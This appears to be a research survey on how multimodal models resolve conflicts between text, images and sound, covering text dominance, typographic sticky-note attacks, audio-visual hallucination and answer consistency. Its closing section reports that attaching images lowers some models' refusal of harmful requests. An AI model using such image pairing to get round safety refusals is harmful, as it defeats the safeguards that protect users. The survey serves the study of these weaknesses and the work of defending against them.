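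Telling the model to focus on the image barely helped. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaVA-NeXT on 1,000 examples raised its accuracy from 28.7% to 71.3% when the text passage was wrong, but lowered it from 92.3% to 87.6% when the passage was correct.

In these tests the model has to work out which source the question is about. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) instead asks specifically for the content of the image or of the caption. Every model it tested still did worse when the two disagreed.

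### When following the text is reasonable

A passage usually states the answer outright, while a model has to interpret an image, so the text may be the better evidence. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) separated the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. They showed four small open models 2,765 conflicts, such as an image of a blue sky paired with a passage that calls it grey, and blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees.

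Their model of the final preference is

$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0 .$$

Here $s$ is the log odds that the model prefers the passage's answer to the image's, and the prior $\pi_0$ is the value of $s$ when the model has only the question. The evidence terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far the passage alone and the image alone shift $s$ from that prior, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are their weights. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source and then predicted cases with two. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation.

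A model can follow the text even when it gives images more weight, because the text evidence can be stronger. With clean inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. For Qwen3.5 on photographs of real-world scenes, it was 2.88 times as strong. That model gave text only 0.675 times the weight of images, but 2.88 × 0.675 = 1.94, so the text still counted for nearly twice as much. On documents the product was 0.95, so the image counted for slightly more.

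Following the text is therefore reasonable only if the model's confidence is justified. The evidence terms come from the model's own answers, so a model that treats any fluent sentence as true would also appear to have strong text evidence.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) compares models with an ideal observer that gives each source a weight of 1. The four models it tested gave images weights between 0.59 and 0.90 and text weights between 0.61 and 0.78, so all of them underused both. It also tested pairs of conflicts in which the image and the text swapped claims. LLaVA-1.6 followed the text both times in 40.9% of pairs, but in another 40.6% it gave the same answer whichever source supported it. A test that runs each conflict in only one direction would count those repeated answers as trust in text.

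The balance between modalities also shifts with difficulty. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) gave five models a formula and a graph that disagreed about the roots of a polynomial. The models mostly used the formula for straight lines, but relied increasingly on the graph for higher degrees. Across all their tasks, the share of image-based answers minus the share of text-based ones ranged from +56.8 to −74.4 points. The shift would make sense if harder formulas gave the models weaker evidence about the roots, though the weight the models give each modality could also have changed.

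### A misleading word in the picture

Text inside an image can mislead a model too, though there is rarely a good reason to trust it. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to "taxi". The model had to choose which of the two the image showed. For comparison, they covered the word and asked again.

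Without the word, nearly every model scored above 97%. With it, 99 CLIP-style encoders lost 26 percentage points on average. LLaVA-1.6 fell to 58.4% with 7 billion parameters, 58.0% with 13 billion and 84.9% with 34 billion. All three versions use the same CLIP encoder, which scores only 33.9% by itself, so the largest language model seems to make up for much of the encoder's weakness. GPT-4o fell only to 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 to 91.1%. Larger models are not always more resistant, though, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%. In a preliminary experiment, replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more resistant one brought no clear gain.

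### Sounds that only the picture suggests

Omni models, which take in sound as well as images and text, behave differently from the older vision-language models. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 1,000 examples in which a sentence, a picture and a sound each pointed to a different subject. The models were asked what each example was mainly about, and eight followed the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture in 72% of cases and the sentence in 7%. Every model chose the sound less than 21% of the time, and most chose it 10% of the time or less. The question has no right answer, so the results show preferences rather than errors.

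The questions in *AVHBench* and *The Curse of Multi-Modalities*, both from 2024, have right answers. For *AVHBench*, Kim, Oh and colleagues collected 2,136 videos, about half of them with a soundtrack from another video. They asked models whether a visible object was making a sound and whether an audible object was visible. Six early models scored between 16% and 61% on the first question and between 18% and 59% on the second. Always answering "yes" would score 50%. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" almost every time.

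Most of the models did better with only the relevant signal. OneLLM's accuracy on visible objects rose from 53.7% with picture and sound to 76.5% with the picture alone. It scored 76.6% when the researchers replaced both signals with machine-written captions. Training Video-LLaMA on 87,624 questions and better aligning its audio features raised its scores from about 50% to 77.3% on sounds and 83.9% on sights. The training questions had the same form as the test, but the model also improved on two other datasets.

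*The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models report things that one modality suggests but the other lacks. In one video, a hammer is visible while the soundtrack has only speech and birdsong, and models reported hearing hammering. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly denied such sounds 34% of the time, and correctly denied sights suggested only by sound, such as lightning when thunder is heard, 82% of the time. All six models that processed both audio and video were better at rejecting false sights than false sounds. Leng and colleagues think this is because training data contains far more visual material. In a case study, blurring the video made the model less likely to report a false sound, which suggests that the picture caused the error.

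The problem persists in newer tests. *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026) used 300 first-person clips and 1,000 questions about sound, and found that models often based their answers on what the picture suggested. *SVHalluc* (2026) extends the tests from noises such as barking to the content of speech, and reports that Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 2.5 Pro still have trouble relating what people say in a video to what it shows.

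Models can also get individual facts right but fail to combine them. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), nine omni models averaged 94.7% on questions about single facts. The researchers then wrote questions that combined two or three facts across sound and vision, using only facts that all nine models had answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 64.1% and 62.3%. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) found that the gap between what models perceive and what they use widens as modalities are added. Answers improved substantially when a model first described each input in words, much as they did with captions in *AVHBench*.

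### One question in three forms

If models use text more readily than other signals, a question should be harder for them as an image than as text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on questions given as text, as an image of the text, and as a mixture of the two. It kept only the questions that a model could transcribe from the image without a mistake. The table gives, in percent, the share of questions with the same answer in all three forms, averaged over four tests, and accuracy on two of those tests.

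| Model | Same answer in all forms | MMLU, text | MMLU, image | School maths, text | School maths, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 95.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 84.7 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| InternVL3, 14 billion | 78.4 | 82.9 | 83.0 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 84.4 | 77.0 | 91.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 50.5 |
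| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 47.0 | 31.4 | 76.5 | 54.5 |

Most models did better with text, but InternVL3 did slightly better with images. A model with the same accuracy in each form can still give inconsistent answers, because it may miss different questions. Of the questions GPT-5-mini could solve in one form, it failed 8.7% in at least one other. The models might have seen the published questions as text during training, so van Sprang and colleagues also wrote new systems of equations. Qwen2.5-VL solved 87.2% of these as text and 75.2% as images, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well with both.

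Changing the resolution or colour of the image also changed answers, though changing the font did not. With ten versions of each image, GPT-5-mini's consistency dropped to 67.6%. Part of that drop occurs because more versions give the answers more chances to differ.

Models also lose accuracy when a question arrives as speech instead of text, and the loss grows with the amount of reasoning required. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni lost an average of 3.1% on standard tests but 19.7% on tests that need more reasoning. The paper's own model, TextPro-SLM, gives its language model a transcript together with embeddings that describe intonation. On high-school mathematics it lost 3.5%, compared with 18.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

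### Why the form matters

Information loss in the encoder, one proposed cause of the gap, explains little of it for clean images of text, because the models can transcribe them. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) tested this on 500 mathematics problems. Models did well when given the text they had extracted from the image, and worse when they reasoned from the image directly. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models could transcribe a passage shown as an image almost perfectly but used it differently from the same passage in plain text.

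Another explanation is that models learn to reason mostly from text. Image embeddings may then carry the right meaning without triggering the reasoning that the equivalent words would. Deng and colleagues offer a theoretical version. Their bound on the error for multimodal inputs includes the term

$$\frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}},$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of text-only and multimodal training examples and $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ measures the mismatch between the two kinds. The matching term for text-only inputs has $M$ on top. If 95% of the data is text, the mismatch counts 19 times as heavily against multimodal inputs. But these are upper limits on the error, so they make the explanation plausible without proving it. TextPro-SLM's results fit it, since its input is already close to text.

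Sequence length could matter too. A short question takes a few dozen tokens as text but can take several hundred as an image. Van Sprang and colleagues found that the number of image tokens affected accuracy even when a model had read the text correctly. But changing the number of tokens usually changes the resolution, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. The researchers also found that models with more similar internal vectors for the text and image versions of a question gave more consistent answers. This is a correlation, and better training could produce both the similarity and the consistency.

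### Refusals

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and much of it uses text. *MMAligner* (2026) compared how often four open models refused unsafe requests written as text and equivalent requests that combined text with an image. The average refusal rate was 31.61% lower with images. For two of the models, it fell from about 80% to below 50%.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and reached a different conclusion, that refusal depends mainly on the text of the request. Five of the ten refused more than 90% of directly harmful requests, whatever image came with them. When the question was neutral, the models refused more often with images of harmful text than with harmful photographs, which suggests that readable words trigger the refusal.

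Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, dispute this. They tested 17 open models in 22 settings, with and without an attached image, on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that merely sound risky. If $H$ and $F$ are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

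$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big).$$

With an image attached, Qwen3-VL-2B refused more requests but was worse at distinguishing harmful ones from harmless ones. Its refusals rose from 90.1% to 96.8% of harmful requests and from 40.0% to 74.1% of harmless ones. Its threshold for refusing, where a lower value means more refusals, fell from −0.52 to −1.25. Its $d'$, which measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, fell from 1.54 to 1.21.

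Adding an image made models stricter in 10 settings and looser in 7, with no clear change in the other 5. The largest fall in refusals of harmful requests was 32.5 points. An average over several models, like the one in *MMAligner*, can therefore hide changes in opposite directions. The two results are partly compatible, although Zhang and colleagues call the earlier conclusion incorrect. The earlier study used plainly harmful requests, which many models refuse almost every time, so an image could make little difference. The text of a request can still matter most even if an image shifts the threshold for refusal.

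The evidence for audio is thinner. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared models' responses to the same prompts given as speech and as text. Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to speech and Qwen2 to text, but the differences were modest.

Retraining can change whether an attached image makes a model stricter or looser, as well as how often the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5 released by the developers of VLGuard, a safety training dataset, and found that an image made one stricter and the other looser. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no retraining. It found that the internal refusal signal a model learns from text also works for images and video, but can make the model refuse safe inputs. Its method removes the offset between the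 modalities' internal vectors before strengthening the signal, and improved safety at least as much as retraining did.
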